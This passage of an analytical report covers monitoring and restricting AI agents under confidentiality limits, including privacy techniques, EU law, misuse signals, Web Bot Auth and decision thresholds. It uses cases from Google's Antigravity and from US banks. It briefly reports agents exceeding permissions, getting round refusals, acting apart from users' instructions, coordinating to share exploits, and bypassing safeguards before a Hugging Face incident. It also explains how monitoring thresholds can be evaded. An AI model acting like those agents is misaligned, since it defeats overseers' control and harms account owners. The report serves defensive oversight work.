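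The missing sessions can also bias what the provider learns from the rest. Suppose that 2 million of 10 million sessions belong to customers with zero data retention, and that an agent failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 of those sessions because it involves software that only banks use. The failure then occurs 200 times, or in 1 in 50,000 sessions overall. The provider checks the other 8 million sessions and finds no cases. Using the rule of three, which divides three by the number of sessions checked to get an upper bound, it would conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 2.7 million, a bound more than 50 times lower than the true overall rate.

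### When the customer investigates itself

Sending the alert to the customer makes sense if the customer is the victim. A company whose key has been stolen, or whose agent has gone beyond its task, knows which projects it has authorised and who it has hired to test its security, so it can resolve many cases faster than Anthropic's staff could.

If the customer is the attacker, the same alert warns it to change methods. Anthropic wrote in September that flags go directly to the customer. By November, Anthropic had partly addressed this problem. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also receives an alert, though it cannot see the related data. A dishonest customer can't hide the alert, but it can claim that a security exercise caused it. Anthropic would then have to accept the explanation, ask for evidence, or restrict the customer without having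 seen what it did.

Large, regulated companies are unlikely to organise cyberattacks themselves. A more plausible threat is a corrupt employee, particularly one who manages the storage or handles the alerts. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if records disappear or if nobody answers an alert.

The provider also finds it harder to measure its own accuracy. Suppose the software creates 1,000 Safety Cases, and customers report back on 400 of them, confirming that 40 were real. That is 10% of the answered cases, but the share across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4%, if none of the unanswered cases was real, to 64%, if all of them were. If most flags are wrong, as is likely for rare misuse, customers may stop checking them carefully, which would make their reports less reliable too.

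OpenAI's design also creates a problem for innocent customers. A professional security tester's agents may produce a series of severe alerts, and OpenAI can act on these without seeing that the target's owner permitted the test. To appeal, the tester may have to share the confidential material that zero data retention was supposed to protect, and a contract with the owner may forbid this.

### Sharing totals instead of transcripts

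A provider can learn how common a failure is without seeing transcripts if customers count cases in their own records and send only the totals. But a total can still reveal confidential information if it covers very few customers.

A simple protection is an *aggregation threshold*, which removes any result based on too few customers. Clio, Anthropic's tool for clustering conversations, uses one. Such a threshold can also hide rare events. In the earlier example of 100 failures that came from about two clients, a threshold of ten clients would remove all 100.

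An outsider can also try to get around a threshold. If the threshold is ten accounts, an outsider who wants to learn about one patient's conversation could open nine accounts and fill them with similar conversations. The resulting cluster would meet the threshold, but nine of its ten accounts would belong to the outsider, so its summary might reveal something about the patient. In Clio, the steps that remove private information from descriptions and summaries would also have to miss the detail.

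*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on what the other accounts contain. It adds random noise to a result so that the result would be almost as likely without any one customer's records. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one customer, and any set S of possible results:

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, removing one customer can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 1.65.

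Suppose a provider counts how many customers have experienced each of 10,000 possible failures, and each customer counts towards at most one of them. To achieve ε = 0.5, it adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε = 2 to every count. This noise is usually small, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. But among 10,000 counts, some will be far off by chance. If most of the failures never occurred, the provider has to ignore counts below about 18 to keep the expected number of false discoveries under one. Real failures then have these chances of being noticed:

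| Customers affected | Chance that the noisy count reaches 18 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.9% |
| 18 | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% |

The method therefore works for a failure that affects 30 customers and hides one that affects three.

Counting sessions instead of customers makes this worse. If a customer can have up to 1,000 failed sessions, hiding that customer's presence requires 1,000 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 2,800. The 100 failures that a provider expected among 10 million sessions would be too few to detect against that noise. The provider could protect single sessions instead, which needs little noise, but the result could then reveal that a particular customer had a serious problem.

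The size of the error also depends on who adds the noise. In the example, someone has to see all the exact counts before adding it. If 10,000 customers trust no one with their counts and each adds its own noise, the total error has a standard deviation of about 280, enough to hide a failure that affects 100 customers.

Differential privacy is suited to tracking common failures across customers who would otherwise share nothing. It can't help a provider find a single customer who is misusing the service, because it is designed to make any one customer's presence hard to detect.

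### Analysing records inside protected hardware

*Confidential computing* is another way to compare records, using an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to inspect. Before sending any data, the customer asks the hardware for a signed statement of which program it is running (*remote attestation*). If it is the agreed program, the customer releases its key, and the program decrypts the records, analyses them and returns only the agreed result.

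In principle, several customers could send records to the same program, which might report that one stolen credential had appeared at three companies without revealing anything else. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced using confidential computing this way. In November, OpenAI was testing the technology in a closed trial of Private Inference, which is meant to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI while the model processes them.

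*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the problems that the hardware would leave open. Updates are particularly awkward for misuse detection. A provider may want to change its detector as soon as attackers change their methods, but each change produces a new program that customers have to check or trust.

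### Data protection and liability in the EU

In 2020, Javadi and colleagues raised data protection and liability as obstacles to monitoring. Both obstacles remain when the records move to the customer's cloud.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation distinguishes a *controller*, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, who handles it on the controller's instructions. A model provider is usually a processor for the names, emails or medical notes in a business customer's prompts. If the provider searches that data to enforce its own rules, it is deciding the purpose itself, so it counts as a controller for that search under Article 28.

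A controller needs its own legal basis for searching the records. The most likely basis is a legitimate interest, such as preventing cyberattacks, provided the search is necessary and the interests of the people in the data do not outweigh the controller's. It needs a further justification to search health data. The provider therefore has a reason to collect as little as possible, although more context would help it clear innocent customers.

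Software analysis counts as processing even if no person reads the data, so these rules still apply to the provider when the customer controls the storage. Customer control strengthens the argument that the provider is only a processor, especially if the customer orders the scan and receives the alerts. But OpenAI and Anthropic also receive a signal for their own use, which weakens that argument.

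A provider may learn things it would be legally safer not to know. EU law generally protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that its users store, as long as the service does not know about the material and acts quickly once it does. In 2020, when this rule was in the E-Commerce Directive, a company could worry that it would lose this protection by searching its records.

The Digital Services Act has since replaced that part of the directive. Under Article 7, a service does not lose protection merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith, and under Article 8 authorities can't impose a general duty to monitor. A service that finds something illegal still has to act on it. This protection fits a code host fairly well, but a model provider may not qualify, because its own model writes the output. Where the protection does apply, an alert that contains only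 a category and a severity probably doesn't give the provider knowledge of a specific illegal act. Withholding content from the provider may therefore reduce its legal exposure as well as protect its customers' data.

Another EU law, the AI Act, gives companies reasons to keep more. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to track and report serious incidents, which is difficult if they know only the category of an alert. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, companies that use such systems will generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, longer than 30 days.

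The new Product Liability Directive could discourage providers from storing transcripts. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and counts the destruction of private files as damage. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, so if a user's agent deleted their family photos, a stored transcript could help the user win a case against the provider.

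### Split logs and missing ground truth

Confidentiality adds to problems that providers would have anyway. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on workshops and published literature to list obstacles to monitoring AI systems. These obstacles include logs split between several places and a lack of *ground truth*, meaning a reliable account of what happened.

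Customer-controlled storage splits the logs further. The customer has the content, a cloud company may run the scan, and the model provider has an alert. The receiving service has its own record, which zero data retention does not remove. OpenAI notes that data sent to outside services falls under those services' retention policies. If an agent publishes private code on GitHub, GitHub has the time and the account, but it has no transcript identifier it could use to ask the customer for the right session.

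Customer reports are the closest these systems have to ground truth, but they cover only what the software flagged. To measure what the software misses, a customer could, with the provider's agreement, stage harmless attacks across several sessions and accounts and check which ones produce an alert. The provider would need only the totals. If the software found 14 of 20 staged attacks, the estimated miss rate would be 30%, though with so few cases the true rate for attacks of that kind could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

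## Which signals to watch and how they should change access

A provider that cannot read its customers' transcripts can still count requests, errors and refused permissions. The following table covers nine kinds of signal. In the last column, "good" means somebody measured how the signal relates to a bad outcome. "Fair" means the signal appeared in documented cases, but nobody measured its false positives. "Weak" means ordinary use often produces the signal, or there is hardly any evidence for it.

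| Signal | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation | Who can see it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and delegation, such as a missing signature or a token used from a new place | A stolen credential, or one agent posing as another | Old software, or a company that has changed its cloud supplier | Receiving service; model provider for its own accounts | Fair for stolen credentials, weak for a missing signature |
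| Request volume and timing | Resold access, distillation, an agent in a loop | An expert user or a scheduled job | Both | Weak until the provider has linked the accounts |
| Mix of tools or endpoints (the addresses at which an API accepts requests) | A stolen account, or an agent that has left its task | The customer has launched a new product | Model provider for all tools; receiving service for its own endpoints | Weak |
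| Errors and retries | A failing agent, or an intruder trying many ways in | A hard task or a slow build | Both | Good for failure (trouble roughly doubled the failure rate in Claude Code), fair for intrusion |
| Irreversible actions | More damage if something is wrong | Ordinary work, such as emailing a customer | Model provider; receiving service for its own systems | Weak as a warning, useful for ranking flags |
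| Attempts beyond granted permissions | Out-of-scope action or theft | Permissions that nobody has updated | Receiving service sees refusals; model provider also sees attempts to get round them | Fair: agents did this before they attacked Hugging Face |
| User interruptions | The agent is stuck or has misunderstood | The user already has what they need | Model provider | Fair: about half in Claude Code suggested trouble |
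| Similarity across accounts | One actor with many accounts | Many customers of one popular agent | Both | Fair: it led Anthropic to coordinated accounts |
| Coordination between agents | Agents sharing exploits or credentials | A customer that lets its agents work together | Model provider; receiving service if agents share a credential | Fair: clear at OpenAI in July 2026, untested in ordinary traffic |

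A good first signal to monitor is an agent's attempts to exceed its permissions. A service can count refusals without reading prompts, and there are few innocent reasons for an agent to get the same data by another route after a refusal. The next signal is credentials that appear in unrelated accounts, since this is also detectable without reading prompts and rarely innocent.

Request volume is a poor signal to start with, because heavy traffic can be routine. Al Bayan's *«جيه بي مورغان» يتهم شركات التكنولوجيا المالية بالضغط على أنظمته* relays a CNBC report on an internal JPMorgan Chase memo. According to the memo, the bank received about 1.89 billion data requests in a single month, and customers directly caused only 13% of them. Most of the others were routine jobs run by intermediaries such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to budgeting apps. Although the bank was not under attack,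 it objected to the load and planned to charge for it.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

To use these signals, a provider has to identify the agent, monitor what it does, and keep some record of its actions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses one measure for each.

An *agent identifier* shows that an interaction involves an AI agent, and may show which agent. The company that runs the agent can attach an "agent card" with details such as the user, the agent's goal and permissions, the tools it can use and past incidents. A card could give a code host some idea of what the agent behind a pull request was supposed to do, which the host otherwise lacks. But the host would have to trust whoever filled in the card, and the principal may not want to reveal the goal.

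*Real-time monitoring* means that software checks activity as it happens and can step in. It does not require storing the activity, but it finds only problems that the software can recognise immediately, such as a leaked password or a broken usage limit. Chan and colleagues also want it to combine information from several agents. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank. Prices that rise and fall together may be a sign that agents are colluding. For very large transactions, Chan and colleagues suggest pausing the agent until the user explicitly approves.

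*Activity logs* record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Some harm takes a long time to appear, and a user can replace one agent with another that continues its work. Investigators may then need old logs from several agents, which they can't get if the logs are deleted after 30 days.

Chan and colleagues did not test these measures and called for more research rather than immediate adoption. They suggested that receiving services could enforce the measures by refusing agents without identifiers. An agent could get around this rule by using the ordinary website and behaving like a person.

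### How an agent can sign its requests

Services have long recognised automated visitors by their network addresses or by the user-agent line, which anyone can copy. Bloomberg's older report *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes a large bank's dealings with Cushion, an app that logged in to customers' accounts and disputed fees. The bank asked Cushion's founder for a list of IP addresses so that it could avoid flagging the app's computers as suspicious, but weeks later it warned that it might block them.

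*Web Bot Auth* replaces such lists with cryptographic signatures. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is developing it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol in a draft that may still change:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
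2. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request. It adds the signature, a list of what the signature covers, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
3. The receiving service fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the service can log, limit or block that web address, much as it would an IP address.

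A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol does not cover delegation either, so a bank cannot learn from a signature or a fingerprint which customer an agent represents or what that customer allowed.

A signature may also cover less than a service expects. At minimum, it covers the website's name and the address of the key, but not the page or the content. Anyone who has seen the request can therefore reuse the signature for a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also let agents sign the type of request, the page and a digest of the content, and a bank should require all three for payments.

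The main benefit is that an operator can keep its address when it replaces its keys, which lets a service build a record of how that operator's agents behave. However, an operator with a bad record can move to a new address, and the protocol is not designed to prevent this. A service should therefore give unfamiliar addresses low limits at first, even when their signatures are valid.

### Six ways to respond

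The right response depends on the suspected problem as well as on the strength of the evidence:

- **Log.** The provider records more detail and puts the session in a queue for review. This hardly affects the client, but it reduces privacy.
- **Slow down.** A lower rate limit works well against overload and loops, and gives reviewers time. It does little against a single bad payment.
- **Read-only access.** The agent can look at data but not change anything. This prevents deletions and transfers, but not the theft of data.
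- **Confirmation by the principal.** The provider holds one action until the principal approves it through a channel that the agent can't use. This suits mistakes and out-of-scope actions, but is useless if the principal is the attacker. People who receive too many requests may also approve them without reading.
- **Suspension.** The provider stops a session, a token or an account. It should choose the narrowest of these that would stop the harm.
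- **Notice to the other provider.** A receiving service tells the model provider, or the other way round, so that the company with the missing records can investigate.

A provider doesn't have to try these in order. If it is confident that someone has stolen a token, it should revoke the token immediately, because asking the account to confirm might only alert the thief.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

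Let p be the probability that a flagged client would cause harm, H the harm that a restriction would avert, and C the cost of restricting an innocent client. The expected cost of restricting is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pH. The provider should restrict when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C/(C + H)

If C is 1 and H is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A single flag that is right 1% of the time falls below it. If the provider restricted 100 clients on that basis, it would do a total harm of 99 to innocent clients to prevent a harm of 50.

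Several flags on one account can be enough to justify restricting it. In the earlier example, ten misusers and about four innocent accounts had at least three flags, so p was about 71%. But p fell below 5% once the pool included 200 professional security testers. This is still above the 2% threshold, so the rule would have the provider restrict more than 200 innocent accounts to stop ten misusers. That may be acceptable for a brief identity check, but suspending a tester's account could stop their work. If C is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the provider should leave these accounts alone until it knows more.

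The provider has to compare a restriction with milder ones as well as with doing nothing. Suppose a misused account would cause 50 units of harm. Read-only access would prevent 45 of these but do 1 unit of harm to an innocent client, while suspension would prevent all 50 but do 10 units of harm to an innocent client. Suspension is better than doing nothing if the probability of misuse is above 17%. But compared with read-only access, it prevents only 5 more units of harm and does 9 more to an innocent client, so it is better only above 9/(9 + 5), or 64%. Between 2% and 64%, read-only access is the best choice.

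C and H should include everyone's losses. A provider that counts only its own will restrict access too readily when a mistaken restriction mostly hurts customers, and not readily enough when the victims are third parties.

### A flag, a decision and an appeal

In the earlier log, an account with a valid token clones a private repository, creates a public one and pushes the same files to it. If the code host reviewed 1,000 past cases like this and found 960 intended releases, 25 agent mistakes, 10 thefts and 5 out-of-scope actions, the probability of harm would be 4%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

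The host can hide the new repository until the owner of the organisation confirms the release. If briefly delaying an intended release does 1 unit of harm and hiding a leak prevents 50, a leak probability of about 2% is enough to justify hiding the repository, so the host hides it. The host asks the owner to confirm, rather than the account that pushed the files, because a thief may control that account.

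The host could also revoke the token. This would keep a thief out of the company's other repositories, but would interrupt an innocent team's automatic builds. If a wrongful revocation does 30 units of harm and a justified one prevents a further 200, revoking is worthwhile only when the probability of theft is above 30/230, or 13%. Only 1% of the past cases were thefts, so the host leaves the token active.

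Then the host notices that the push came from a network the company had never used. This was true of 6 of the 10 thefts and 30 of the other 990 cases. The probability of theft is therefore 6/36, or about 17%, so the host revokes the token. It tells the owner what it saw, what has stopped working and how to appeal.

The owner appeals within an hour and explains that the company moved its builds to a new cloud supplier that morning and meant to publish the code. A host employee who was not involved in the decision asks the owner to sign in with a physical security key and confirm the list of files. If 27 of the 30 innocent owners could do this, but only one in 100 thieves could, the probability of theft drops to about 0.2%. The host issues a new token, publishes the repository and records both restrictions as false positives.

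An owner who fails the check should get further review. With these numbers, about a third of those who fail would be innocent owners who had, for example, lost the security key. If the owner instead replies that the agent was only supposed to fix a bug, the host should keep the repository hidden and send the time and any session identifier to the model provider.

If a slow appeal kept builds stopped for two weeks, the harm from a wrongful revocation might rise from 30 to 300, which would raise the threshold to 60%. The host would then have been wrong to revoke the token at 17%. Providers with slow appeals therefore need much stronger evidence before they suspend anyone.

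### Google's restriction of OpenClaw users

In February 2026, Google cut off customers of Antigravity, its coding-agent product, who had given their Antigravity login to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The login let OpenClaw use the Gemini models included in their subscriptions, some of which cost $250 a month. PiunikaWeb (2026) dates the first wave of error messages to around 12–14 February.

On 23 February, Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, explained the restriction. According to The Indian Express (2026), he said a large increase in "malicious usage" had degraded the service, but acknowledged that some users had not known they were breaking the rules. Users said they had received no warning. PiunikaWeb reports that Google blocked accounts where most activity came from tools other than Antigravity, and in many cases over 90% did.

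That share is probably a good signal that a customer is using another tool, but it does not show malice. Google's stated problem was overload, and slowing this traffic would have removed much of it with less harm to customers. One subscriber suggested slowing it in *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on Google's developer forum, and noted that Google already had rate limits and weekly caps.

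Google could presumably have set a lower limit just for the accounts using other tools, since it could identify their traffic well enough to block them. That holds even if the existing limits had not prevented the overload and stricter limits for everyone would have affected ordinary users. Google could also have warned these accounts first. Suspension would have made sense for anyone who then got around the new limit.

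Appeals were also slow. In the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one user regained access after two weeks without knowing whether an appeal had helped. Another had heard nothing from support. A third said OpenClaw had used the Antigravity login by default without telling them. On 27 February, Google announced it would restore access for everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools, but it kept the ban on such use.

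Mohan said the restriction affected only Antigravity, but some users reported losing their whole Google account. If wrongly suspending someone from a coding tool does 1 unit of harm and a correct suspension prevents 50, the threshold for suspension is 2%. Wrongly cutting off email, photos and other services might be 25 times as harmful, which would raise the threshold to 33%.

Google changed its terms on 1 December. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that users who violate the terms can now lose access only to Antigravity, not to the rest of their Google account, and can appeal. According to Copes (2026) in *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon*, the new terms also let other coding tools run Antigravity as a subagent but still forbid passing its login to another program. A detector therefore has to distinguish these two uses, even though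 another company's tool starts the work in both.

### US banks and outside agents

In October 2026, several American banks restricted AI agents that log in with a customer's password. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) links the timing to the launch of Muse, a personal assistant from Meta. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab blocked these agents. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, effective 24 November, customers use agents at their own risk and any transaction an agent starts counts as authorised.

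Banks already have trouble with the first signal in the table, because an agent that uses a customer's password has the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to distinguish one agent from another, or an authorised agent from a rogue one. A bank can't set a lower payment limit for agents if it can't tell which logins are theirs.

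Read-only access is therefore a reasonable response, as long as it comes through a separate connection. Citigroup and JPMorgan still let customers share balances through approved intermediaries. Schwab is building a connection that will let outside agents check balances and do research but not move money, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to authorise transfers out of an account, which amounts to confirmation by the principal.

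There is little evidence that agents have caused losses so far. Axios reported that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers. Nair, Basil and colleagues report in *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* that Morgan Stanley blocked outside agents without having seen a rogue one. Schwab blocks attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, but that figure includes only the agents it recognises.

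Even a low probability that a transfer is unwanted can justify a restriction if the transfer is large and hard to reverse. If an unwanted transfer would cost a customer $5,000 and making a legitimate one by hand takes $5 worth of effort, a restriction is justified once that probability exceeds 0.1%.

But blocking the agent would cost some customers more than $5. National Law Review cites a warning that agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the move would earn an extra $320 to $490 a year. If the customer would never move the money by hand, C is at least $320, and the threshold for blocking the agent rises to about 6%. Asking the customer to confirm each transfer would preserve most of this gain and still stop unwanted payments.

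In November, banks also tightened controls on their internal agents, mainly in response to the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes limits on agents' credentials and working time, activity records that agents cannot access, and "kill switches" that disconnect a malfunctioning agent. Banks are also testing backup processes because shutting down an agent can interrupt work such as loan processing.

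Backups make it easier to act on weak evidence because they reduce the harm of a wrongful shutdown. Suppose a wrongful shutdown does 10 units of harm and a justified one prevents 50. A bank should then shut the agent down if the probability that the shutdown is justified is above 17%. If a backup reduces the harm of a wrongful shutdown to 2, that threshold falls to 4%.

### Sharing signals and reporting incidents

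A receiving service could send the model provider a short notice so that the two can match their records. The notice should include the time, the service's account or session identifier, the action and the reason for suspicion. For a leaked credential, the service can send a *hash*, a code calculated from the credential. A provider that already has the credential can calculate the same code and find the credential in its records, but others can't recover a long random credential from the code.

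Web Bot Auth gives website operators no way to share their assessments of an agent with each other. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy, which should let a company know when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This would help with identification, but it isn't a system for exchanging warnings. Chan and colleagues mention a closer precedent in finance. The US futures market regulator collects identifying information on large traders so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

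Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If ten services suspend a client because of one service's flag, a false positive may do ten times as much harm, even though there is no more evidence against the client. With C at 10 and H still at 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 17%. Two services may also treat each other's flags as independent confirmation when both flags come from the same event. A recipient should therefore check its own records before it restricts anyone, and the sender should issue a correction if an appeal succeeds.

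Existing laws mostly require companies to report incidents to public authorities. US banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable AI models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state, a category that mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act also go to authorities. Some duties run between companies, such as the General Data Protection Regulation's requirement that a processor tell the controller about a breach of personal data. But none of these laws generally requires a code host to tell a model provider that the provider's agent has made a private repository public.

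### Objections

Restrictions will sometimes exclude innocent people. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a developer called Noah whose Google account was disabled in November while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity. According to Copes, the notice claimed that someone had used the account together with several others to break the rules, possibly with a bot. Google later called the ban a false positive unrelated to AI use. Noah had activated a trial subscription on the account after it had been inactive for a long time.

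Google restored the account within a day, but the post about it had reached millions of people and a Google DeepMind employee had promised to help. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form. An appeal process therefore needs a deadline and enough staff to meet it. A provider also can't measure its mistakes by counting successful appeals, because some innocent people give up. It should review a random sample of restricted accounts, including those whose owners never complained.

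A second concern is that providers may cite safety to protect their own products. Banks benefit from keeping deposits on which they pay 0.1% interest. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is blocking outside agents from moving customers' cash while building its own tool to do so. Google also restricted customers who preferred another company's agent.

A bank can have a valid security reason to restrict outside agents even if it also profits from doing so, because it can limit and log its own agent in ways that it can't with an outside one. But it should not count the deposits it keeps by blocking transfers as harm prevented, since customers gain from moving their money. A fair policy would state which controls an agent needs before it can make payments, and give access to any agent that has them. An outside auditor could test whether the bank follows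 this policy by having the bank's own agent and an outside agent with the same controls attempt the same actions.

The third objection is that monitoring agents also means monitoring their users. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many everyday activities, information about agents will reveal much about the people using them, and that companies or governments could abuse it. Requiring identifiers could also push people towards a few approved providers, whose own monitoring may be intrusive. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, and giving investigators identifiable records only when they can show they need them.

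A provider can make monitoring less intrusive by using counts of refusals and errors where those are enough, and by deleting detailed logs once a review clears the client. Detecting attacks spread over several sessions still requires stored records, but a provider should be able to name the harm that each kind of record helps it detect, and stop collecting that kind if it can't.
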